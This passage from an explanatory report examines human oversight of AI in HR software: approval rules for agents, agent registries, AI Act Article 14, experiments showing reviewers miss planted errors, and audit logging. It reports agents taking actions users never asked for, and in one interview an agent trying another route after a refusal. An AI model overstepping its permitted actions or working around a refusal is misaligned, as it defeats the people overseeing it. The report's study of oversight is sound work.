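| --- | --- | --- |
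| Only for high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| For actions that change something | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with an extra check for leaks once the agent has read data | 1,904 | 29 |

Asking only about the most serious actions greatly reduced interruptions but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. The extra check caught 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule about changes and added only nine pauses. This supports Kaptein and colleagues' argument that earlier steps matter. However, the check caught those 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The researchers also replayed old records instead of testing people with live agents.

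The results also suggest that 5% may be too low. The last rule paused the agent on about 22% of its actions in ordinary runs. At that rate, the HR reviewer would have 87 approvals a day, which would take about 43 minutes. The right share for a real HR agent could be higher or lower, because the benchmarks covered different work.

Deciding on the classes is also hard. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with help from an AI model and agreed with 75. He moved 67 to a higher class and 6 to a lower one. Some of the disagreement was about definitions, such as whether notifying a colleague counts as disclosure.

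Tools that connect to an agent through MCP can carry vendors' hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these hints aren't enough to decide which actions need approval. For 61 of 481 tools, a rule based on the hints gave a different approval decision from the researchers' draft labels. In 20 of those cases, the rule would have let the agent act without approval where the draft labels required it.

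The class of an action can depend on details that aren't in its name. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If an agent closes the tab with Marta's half-written dismissal letter, she might lose nothing or an hour's work, depending on the browser and the type of editor.

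Some vendors use an AI model to decide which actions need review, and the model may give different answers for the same action. Cursor, which makes programming software, checks for this by running identical cases repeatedly. If its classifier allows an action six times and blocks it four times, Cursor usually concludes that its policy or instructions are too vague. An HR vendor could use the same test to check whether its model treats a proposed pay cut consistently.

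### How Workday and Microsoft manage agents

A company can't limit or stop an agent it doesn't know about, so vendors have started to offer agent registries, which list a customer's agents and let administrators manage them.

In Workday, an administrator must register an agent, then choose its skills and users, before activating it. When someone gives the agent a task, Workday checks whether that person may use both the agent and the underlying tools. If every employee can open the self-service agent but only managers may use a particular tool, an ordinary employee's request that requires that tool fails. Administrators can run a report before launch to find such mismatches.

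The registry covers agents from Workday, its partners and the customer, but some of the detailed reports on what agents received and produced cover only Workday's own agents. New entries in the data behind these reports can take up to 20 minutes to appear, so the reports are useful for checking an agent's work afterwards but too slow for stopping a bad edit.

Microsoft's registry lists agents from Microsoft and its partners, agents that employees have shared, and agents that the organisation has published. When an employee submits an agent for wider use, an administrator can publish it to the organisation's agent store or reject it. Before installing an agent for users, the administrator reviews the permissions it requests and consents to them.

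Administrators can also block an agent for the whole organisation, but the effect depends on where the agent was built. Blocking an agent built in Copilot Studio affects Copilot and other Microsoft products such as Outlook and Teams. Blocking one built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, so an administrator who wants to stop it completely needs to find out where else it runs.

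Microsoft lets administrators delete agents that employees made with its Agent Builder tool. Deletion is permanent and also removes the agent's files, so blocking the agent is the better choice during an investigation. When an employee leaves, an administrator can assign that person's agents to a new owner in bulk. This step is easy to neglect, but without it an agent may keep working after the only person who understood it has gone.

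Neither registry helps much with agents that employees install themselves. A Microsoft preview feature looks for these agents on company devices. As of August 2026, it could detect seven of them, including the desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but it could block only OpenClaw, and only on company-managed Windows devices.

Registration determines whether an agent may work in the company and who may use it. The employer still needs the limits and approval steps inside the HR product, because registration doesn't determine whether a particular pay change is right.

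### Can people oversee agents that act faster than they do?

Critics doubt that anyone could provide the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for a high-risk agent, such as one that decides which employees get Fridays off.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can understand what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast for that, particularly when several work together. An emergency shutdown depends on someone foreseeing what should trigger it, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Close supervision could also remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

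The point about shutdowns applies mainly to automatic shutdowns. Marta can press a stop button for a reason nobody predicted, but only if she notices the problem in time, and with 400 changes a day she often won't. The point about rollbacks is harder to answer, because once someone has read an email, no design can undo that.

One reply is that people can exercise much of their control before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Baum and Laux wrote with two colleagues, develops this idea. The person in charge writes down four things in advance, which for the Fridays agent might look like this:

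- **Its purpose:** answer requests for Fridays off while keeping enough staff in the warehouse.
- **Its boundaries:** never use health data, and never change pay.
- **What it should take into account:** agreements with the works council, and fair treatment of parents and carers.
- **When it must ask a person:** before any refusal, or if two rules conflict.

The software then has to enforce the boundaries and hand cases back to a person when necessary. Someone later reviews what the agent did across many cases and revises the rules.

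This later inspection can find problems that a manager who approves each action separately might miss. In the paper's example, an agent that manages a professor's calendar has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The Fridays agent could do the same to parents whose childcare keeps changing.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that this approach is compatible with Article 14 because reviewers can monitor the system by comparing its actions with the rules, and the escalation rules involve people again when they need to intervene. The employer would normally write the rules, but the vendor has to build software that follows them. The paper leaves open whether an employer that writes its own detailed rules could modify the system enough to become its provider under Article 25.

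People can't foresee every situation when they write the rules either, so critics could object that this only moves the problem. The objection is much weaker for broad limits than for detailed instructions, because an employer can require approval for every pay change without predicting how an agent might get someone's pay wrong. Broad limits do take more of the reviewer's time, so the arithmetic above applies here too.

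Another objection is that advance rules may create an illusion of control. A company could write an impressive document, hold monthly inspection meetings and never change anything. The paper acknowledges this risk. It argues that the rules should include reasons that people can discuss, that people should be able to check the agent's actions against them, and that revisions should change how the agent behaves. It concludes that current agents don't seem to meet these conditions fully, and that companies should postpone high-risk uses that depend on them. It adds that whether going ahead anyway would breach Article 14 depends on the case.

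For the HR product, the reply works best when the agent's job is narrow. An employer can list everything an agent needs to do to enter an agreed change of hours, and the software can block any other action. Deciding who deserves Fridays off involves judgements that are much harder to write down in advance. The vendor could leave that decision to managers and let the agent collect the requests, check the staffing rules and enter the result.

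## Does human review catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an AI feature's mistakes, but in three experiments from 2026 they missed between 40% and 86% of the errors or harmful actions researchers had planted. Reviewers also reject some correct output, so a review can add more errors than it removes.

### The evidence up to 2024

Part of the problem is automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 aviation experiment in which people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

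Governments nevertheless wrote human review into many of their rules for public-sector algorithms. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of review makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and avoid blame.

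Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. This is a strict test, because a reviewer can improve on the AI's work and still fail if she would have done even better alone. Since then, researchers have studied the kinds of review that business software relies on, such as screening applicants and approving an agent's actions.

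### People who copied a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the invented candidate ranker. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), they asked 528 people in the United States to choose whom to interview for 16 kinds of job, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers check that participants were paying attention. The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

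Participants who picked three of the four qualified men had to take more from one group than from the other. For the better-paid jobs, the researchers estimated these rates:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants picked more White candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
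| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants slightly resisted the AI's recommendations when the bias was most extreme, but hardly at all when it was moderate. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often shifted their choices towards them.

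Because the four men were equally qualified, no single recommendation was wrong, and a participant could have defended following any of them. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations across vacancies, which nobody can see from one vacancy. An employer therefore can't expect a recruiter using the ranker to notice this kind of bias either, however carefully she reads.

The experiment has limits. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and nobody's job depended on the result. The researchers chose four minutes to imitate the time pressure of real screening and didn't test whether people with more time would have done better.

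### Professionals who often ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a lending game, and the researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

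About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have had little effect, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. But they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which is the opposite of automation bias.

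The generic AI still influenced the results. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The professionals also overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of candidate they already preferred, so overrides can add a reviewer's own bias to the decision.

The two experiments differ on how closely people follow an AI. The professionals had money at stake and had stated their own preferences before they saw any applicants, which may have made them more independent. But neither group reliably filtered out the AI's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the Joint Research Centre's study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

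### Approving an agent's actions

People who review an agent's actions have a more repetitive job. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask for permission before it acts, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

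Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task, and at some point a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check that uses a model to judge each command blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

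The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which probably made them less careful than a developer protecting a live database. But Anthropic's data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. That comparison is weaker than the experiment, because people who choose different modes may also do different work.

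People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%.

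Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. An HR officer approving the records agent's changes is probably in a similar position to those testers, because nearly all the changes she sees are fine.

Yan also found that people were worse protected when they set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They let through about 60% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later, and they approved most of what the agent proposed. Advance limits like those for the records agent can still work, but only if they leave nothing to decide later, as with "never change bank details" rather than "ask me about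 bank details".

A long run of approvals isn't a good reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

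### When review adds errors

Suppose the ranker makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If recruiters catch 60% of the errors, about the same rate as Yan's participants who approved each action, they correct 30 and miss 20.

The recruiters also overturn some of the 950 correct recommendations. If they overturn 4% of these, they create 38 new errors and the total rises from 50 to 58, so the review makes the results worse. If they overturn only 2%, they create 19 new errors and the total falls to 39.

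The break-even point is 30 divided by 950, or about 3.2%. More generally, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *w* > *f* × (1 − *w*)

With a catch rate of 60%, the limit on *f* depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors that reviewers correct | Review helps only if they overturn less than |
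| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 120 | 15% of the right ones |
| 50 | 30 | 3.2% of the right ones |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% of the right ones |

A review that was useful last year could start doing harm after the vendor improves the model, even if the recruiters work exactly as before.

Real reviewers can easily introduce more errors than they correct. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored teaching videos, first on their own and then with an AI's scores in front of them. The researchers had planted 26 errors among the AI's scores. The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct scores. If recruiters overturned the ranker's recommendations at those rates, they would increase the number of errors from 50 to 123.

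That didn't happen in the experiment, because the raters rarely changed their own scores. On the scores without planted errors, seeing the AI's comments seemed to make the raters slightly more accurate. But the researcher who set the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments, which may have exaggerated this improvement.

The arithmetic also counts all errors equally. If a recruiter wrongly changes a D to a B, she may spend half an hour on an unnecessary interview, but if she leaves a wrong D in place, a good applicant may lose the job. An employer could reasonably prefer 58 errors to 50 if nearly all the new ones were unnecessary interviews, but it would first have to know which errors its recruiters add.

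### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is the easiest thing to measure, but a higher rate doesn't mean a better review. In the example, the recruiters who made things worse overrode 68 of the 1,000 recommendations, while those who made things better overrode 49.

Groups with the same override rate can also differ in the quality of their review. Recruiters who reversed 49 recommendations at random would match the better group's override rate, but they would leave about 94 errors on average instead of 39.

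To tell these groups apart, an employer has to separate two kinds of override, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls corrective (the AI was wrong) and detrimental (the AI was right). It also has to separate agreement with correct recommendations from agreement with wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will get good results even though they are only complying. For both overrides and agreements, somebody has to establish which recommendations were wrong, either by re-examining a sample, as auditors do, or by planting errors.

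Override rates are still useful as a warning. If one recruiter changes 15% of the grades for a type of job and her colleague changes none, the employer should talk to both. It can also check which applicants benefit from the changes. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for bias, since the professionals in their study used them partly to favour people like themselves.

### What makes reviewers better

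The evidence for particular remedies is weaker than the evidence that there is a problem.

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer probably has the best support. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people stop and think. These reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less than easier ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) hints at why an early judgement could help. Participants answered a question, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the least confident participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident 36%. This was an exploratory analysis of 27 people, and a confident person can be wrong, but it gives the vendor some reason to hide the ranker's grade until the recruiter has noted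 an opinion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Many products could discourage corrections by accident. If the ranker prompts a recruiter for a written reason when she changes a grade, but not when she accepts it, agreeing is quicker. The vendor could ask for a short reason in both cases.

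There is little direct evidence that reviewers do better with fewer cases and more time, though it seems obvious that they would. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, which is consistent with this. But their figures don't show how much a lighter workload would help, or whether people would use the extra time to check more carefully.

Anthropic's other data suggest that it is better to ask people for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught, but it does suggest that they read the plans. For the records agent, this supports showing the manager one preview of the whole change instead of a series of small requests.

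Explanations of the AI's output can make reviewers more or less likely to catch its mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made decisions about tutoring with an AI's advice. Adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to follow the advice when it was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. Tutors were less easily misled than lay people, but even when they saw only the AI's label, their average over-reliance rate was 66%, compared with 76% for lay people. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance. A fluent paragraph about why an applicant deserves a D may persuade recruiters more than it informs them. Links to the relevant lines of the résumé seem safer, but the vendor should test them too.

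There is little evidence that training helps reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some people first took a test that measures unconscious associations between race and status. Their choices afterwards tended to be less stereotypical, by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Reviewers may also need feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

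Those interviews are also the main evidence here on reviewers' authority to disagree with the AI. The 13 volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer, didn't want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI. TechDispatch (2025), a publication on data protection and technology, also questions the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Several of the laws on automated decisions require reviewers to have this authority, but a recruiter can have it formally and still avoid using it if her manager complains about every extra interview. No experiment described here varied how much authority reviewers had.

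### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can test how well its own reviewers catch mistakes. Spain's AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode for practice sessions with deliberate errors. The vendor builds it, and the employer uses it to train reviewers and to test them before launch. In AESIA's family-aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't match the family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the error, mark the amount as wrong and enter the right range.

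For the ranker, such a test could work like this:

1. Experienced recruiters agree on the right grades for 200 old applications, without seeing the ranker's grades.
2. The vendor loads the applications into a test tenant with those grades, but changes 20 of them, making some too high and some too low.
3. Other recruiters work through the applications at their normal speed, without knowing how many grades are wrong.
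4. The employer counts the wrong grades they caught and the right grades they overturned.
5. It shows the recruiters what they missed.

The fourth step needs both counts because a recruiter who distrusts every grade would catch all 20 planted errors but wrongly reject the other 180 grades.

Twenty errors is also a small sample. If a recruiter catches 12 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The employer can learn something about its recruiters as a group from one round of this test, but it shouldn't use the results to rank them individually.

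Tests with planted errors will probably make reviewers look better than they are in everyday work. People know they are being tested, and wrong grades are more common than in normal use. Planted errors also tend to be easy to catch. Dong and colleagues planted errors of at least two points on a five-point scale, and dropped 8 of the original 34 because they weren't valid tests. The raters caught the larger errors more often. A vendor that wants a realistic figure should include grades that are only slightly wrong.

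Planted errors don't show whether reviewers follow a biased pattern in the AI's recommendations. To test that, the vendor could use Wilson and colleagues' design and give different recruiters the same résumés with different names and AI recommendations.

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in the live product could cause a real one. The test that Anthropic commissioned avoided this danger by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the command never ran anything harmful. An HR vendor could similarly show a manager an invented pay change that the software discards whatever she clicks. The vendor shouldn't try this with real applicants' grades, because a recruiter might remember the false one.

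### Checklists and experiments

Planted-error tests take time, and many organisations will prefer a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the reviewer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test measures whether reviewers detect bad output, step in when necessary and correct it accurately.

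Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a company can pass one without having effective oversight. Experiments provide real evidence, but they need people who know how to design them, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. For some risks, nobody agrees on the right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

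Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Every professional in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who used the generic AI had received a warning about discrimination and an explanation of each grade, so an auditor could have ticked both boxes. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on how much harm a missed error could do. The ranker would then need an experiment however good its paperwork was, while a checklist would be enough for the meeting summariser.

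### Drop the reliance on review, or require proof?

People have drawn two different conclusions from this record.

One option is to stop relying on human review as a safeguard. Anthropic has largely done this for routine programming work. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Green's argument also supports this option, because a review that doesn't work can make a bad tool look acceptable. A vendor taking this view would focus on a fairer ranker, tighter limits on the agent and automatic checks.

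An automated check works best when it can compare an action with something definite, such as the user's request or a list of destructive commands. There is no comparable standard for deciding whether an applicant deserved a D, and a second model could easily share the first one's bias. Article 14 of the AI Act will also require that people be able to oversee the ranker, whatever the experiments show. Wilson and colleagues, whose results are among the most discouraging, still wouldn't remove people from hiring decisions, because people are flexible and can be held accountable.

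The other conclusion is to keep human review but require proof that it works. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, proposed making randomised trials of human oversight part of the conformity assessment. It argued that if reviewers couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. Article 14 doesn't include such trials, though the draft European standard covers testing for automation bias.

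A trial could be too expensive for an employer to run alone, especially one that hires six people a year, but the vendor could run one with recruiters from several customers and give the test materials to the rest. This would show whether competent recruiters can catch the ranker's mistakes with the screen and the time they have, though not whether every employer's recruiters are competent.

For the records agent's routine edits, hard limits and automated checks probably deserve more trust than a person who clicks "approve" 400 times a day. For the ranker, the case for requiring proof that recruiters catch its mistakes is stronger, because the decision is a judgement and the applicant may never learn of a mistake. Until the employer has that proof, it should assume that its recruiters correct nothing and ask whether it would still use the grades.

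## How do auditors check that oversight happened?

An auditor has to work from records and from tests of how the software behaves today, because she can't watch recruiters review last year's grades. This is true whether she works for an accounting firm, a certification body or the employer's own audit team.

### Design and operation

Auditors check whether a control would reduce the risk if it worked as planned, and whether it worked that way throughout a period.

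Suppose the HR vendor's software holds every rejection email until a recruiter has recorded a decision. An auditor can check this design in an afternoon by trying to send a rejection without a decision. But if an update on 4 June broke the rule for applications sent from phones, and the vendor fixed it on 19 June, tests in March and September would pass. The auditor would need evidence from between 4 and 19 June to find the failure.

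A control can also operate perfectly and still be badly designed. If an employer requires recruiters to tick a box marked "reviewed", they may tick it every time for a year without opening a résumé.

What counts as a good design depends on what the feature does. COSO, an American body whose framework many companies use for internal controls, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the guidance starts from capabilities such as extracting data or carrying out tasks autonomously. Under that approach, the meeting summariser and the records agent would need different controls even if they ran on the same model.

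The distinction between design and operation matters most when a buyer reads a SOC 2 report, which accountants write about a service company's controls under rules from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that a Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. That period is commonly 12 months but can range from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* describes how auditors examine a sample of days from the period.

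### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act compared

A vendor may show a buyer a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. From December 2027 the candidate ranker will also need a conformity assessment under the AI Act, unless it is exempt as an older system.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI Act conformity assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines | An independent accountant | An outside certification body | For the ranker, the vendor itself |
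| What is in scope | The system and controls that the vendor describes | The way the organisation manages AI | The ranker's design and documents, and the vendor's quality management |
| What a good result shows | The controls in the report worked over the period, as far as the auditor's tests could tell | The organisation has a management system that meets the standard | The vendor has concluded that the ranker meets the Act's requirements |
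| What it doesn't show | That the vendor included the off switch, or that customers' recruiters review anything | That a particular feature has an off switch or produces fair grades | That anyone independent agrees, or that any employer oversees the ranker properly |

A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but human oversight of AI isn't a separate category. A vendor could include an off switch for AI features among its controls, for example to stop data from reaching a model supplier, and the auditor would then test it. A buyer can check for this in a Type 2 report, which describes the tests and their results and includes management's statement and the accountant's opinion, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The Journal adds that a report gives customers useful information about risk but doesn't relieve them of responsibility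 for it.

SOC 2 reports may vary in quality. Accounting firms now produce them in large numbers, and in 2026 the AICPA gave accountants who check other firms' work guidance on the resulting risks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

The AI Act's assessment sounds the most official of the three, but for most Annex III systems no outsider takes part. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires vendors of systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex, which include employment, to use "internal control". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* contains the steps. The vendor of the ranker has to:

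1. verify that its quality management system complies with the Act;
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the ranker meets the requirements, including those on human oversight;
3. verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the ranker after launch match that documentation.

Only biometric systems, under point 1, may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the documentation and the quality management system, then continues to monitor the quality management system. The July 2026 amendment did not change the self-assessment rule, but the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies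 have enough capacity.

Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and authorities can still demand the documents and impose fines. But a buyer shouldn't treat the result as independent evidence. The vendor also does the assessment before launch, when no customer's recruiter has reviewed a grade, and has to repeat it only after a substantial modification.

A more thorough assessor might not test the reviewers either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into specific checks. All seven of its checks on human oversight are checklist items, and none is an empirical test of whether recruiters catch bad grades. They include confirming that a person can take control at any time, that users can disable AI functions, and that tamper-evident logs exist.

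### What a useful record contains

Auditors need a record of each review that somebody else can understand a year later. For the invented HR product, it might look like this:

| | One reviewed ranking | One agent action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature and model version | Ranker 4.2, with the exact version of the supplier's model | Records agent 2.1, with the exact version of the supplier's model |
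| Input | The résumé as submitted; version 3 of the job description | Marta's request; the record of employee 1187, Jonas Weber |
| Output | Grade D; "no forklift permit" | Hours from 40 to 32 and monthly pay from €4,000 to €3,200, from 1 March |
| What the reviewer saw | The résumé alone, then the grade and the reason for it | A preview with the employee's number and department, both changes and the draft email |
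| Decision | Recruiter changed the grade to B and invited the applicant | Manager approved the whole change |
| Reason | "Permit is on page 2" | "Agreed with Jonas on 12 February" |
| Time | Opened 10:02, decided 10:09 | Preview 14:05, approval 14:20, saved 14:21 |
| Setting in force | Ranker on; grade hidden until the recruiter notes an opinion | Approval required for pay; limit of 25% in 30 days |

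Software often doesn't record what the reviewer saw. If the vendor redesigns the screen in May, an auditor who opens an April case in the new version may see an explanation that the recruiter reviewing the case never saw. Saving the screen's version number with each case is a simple fix, as long as the vendor can still reproduce the old version. The software should also save the settings with each event, because the settings page normally shows only current values.

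The employer needs some records that the software can't create. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It calls for evidence that names the reviewer and shows what she may decide, what should make her intervene, whom she contacts about a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the ranker, the employer could keep a dated list of the recruiters who may change grades and the training each has completed.

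### Article 12 and the logging standards

The AI Act requires much less detail. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring it after launch, and helping the customer monitor it.

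The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It doesn't require this for recruiters who review a grade. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, so the vendor must work this out from the system's purpose.

Vendors and customers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The vendor's duty is in Article 19, which Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces. In SaaS, most logs are on the vendor's servers, so a customer that exports nothing may control few of them. The contract should state how long the vendor will keep the logs and in what form the customer can get them. Six months may also be too short, since Colorado's new law requires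 companies to keep records showing compliance for at least three years.

Two standards should eventually provide more detail. One is prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging, from the same series as the draft on human oversight. It has been in public enquiry since 28 May 2026, so its requirements could still change. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the ranker's duties begin.

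The draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so the definition covers a missing review. If a vacancy closes and nobody has opened the applications graded D, the ranker could record this instead of leaving an auditor to notice the gap. Where a harm would be irreversible, the draft also requires the vendor to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

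But the draft mainly concerns the system's behaviour. It explains traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the vendor can verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A vendor could reconstruct how the ranker was functioning without recording how long anybody looked at a résumé. One section covers events that help customers monitor the system, but the section on people involved in review applies to remote biometric identification.

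The other standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. It was still a final draft in September 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and could give vendors the presumption of conformity. Anyone who follows the European draft must also follow some or all of the international standard, so a vendor will probably need both.

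### A log may not show that anyone could intervene

A vendor could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show that oversight was possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes this argument about agents. A basic log records that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the software permitted it. To show that a person could have stopped the action, the vendor also needs evidence that someone had the authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to do so.

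One entry from the invented records agent reads "23:40:07, employee 1187, pay changed, permitted". The entry may be accurate, and the vendor may be able to prove that nobody has altered it. But it doesn't show whether anybody was on duty at 23:40, whether that person could stop the agent, or whether the agent waited ten minutes or a tenth of a second before saving, so an auditor couldn't confirm human oversight even from 5,000 such entries.

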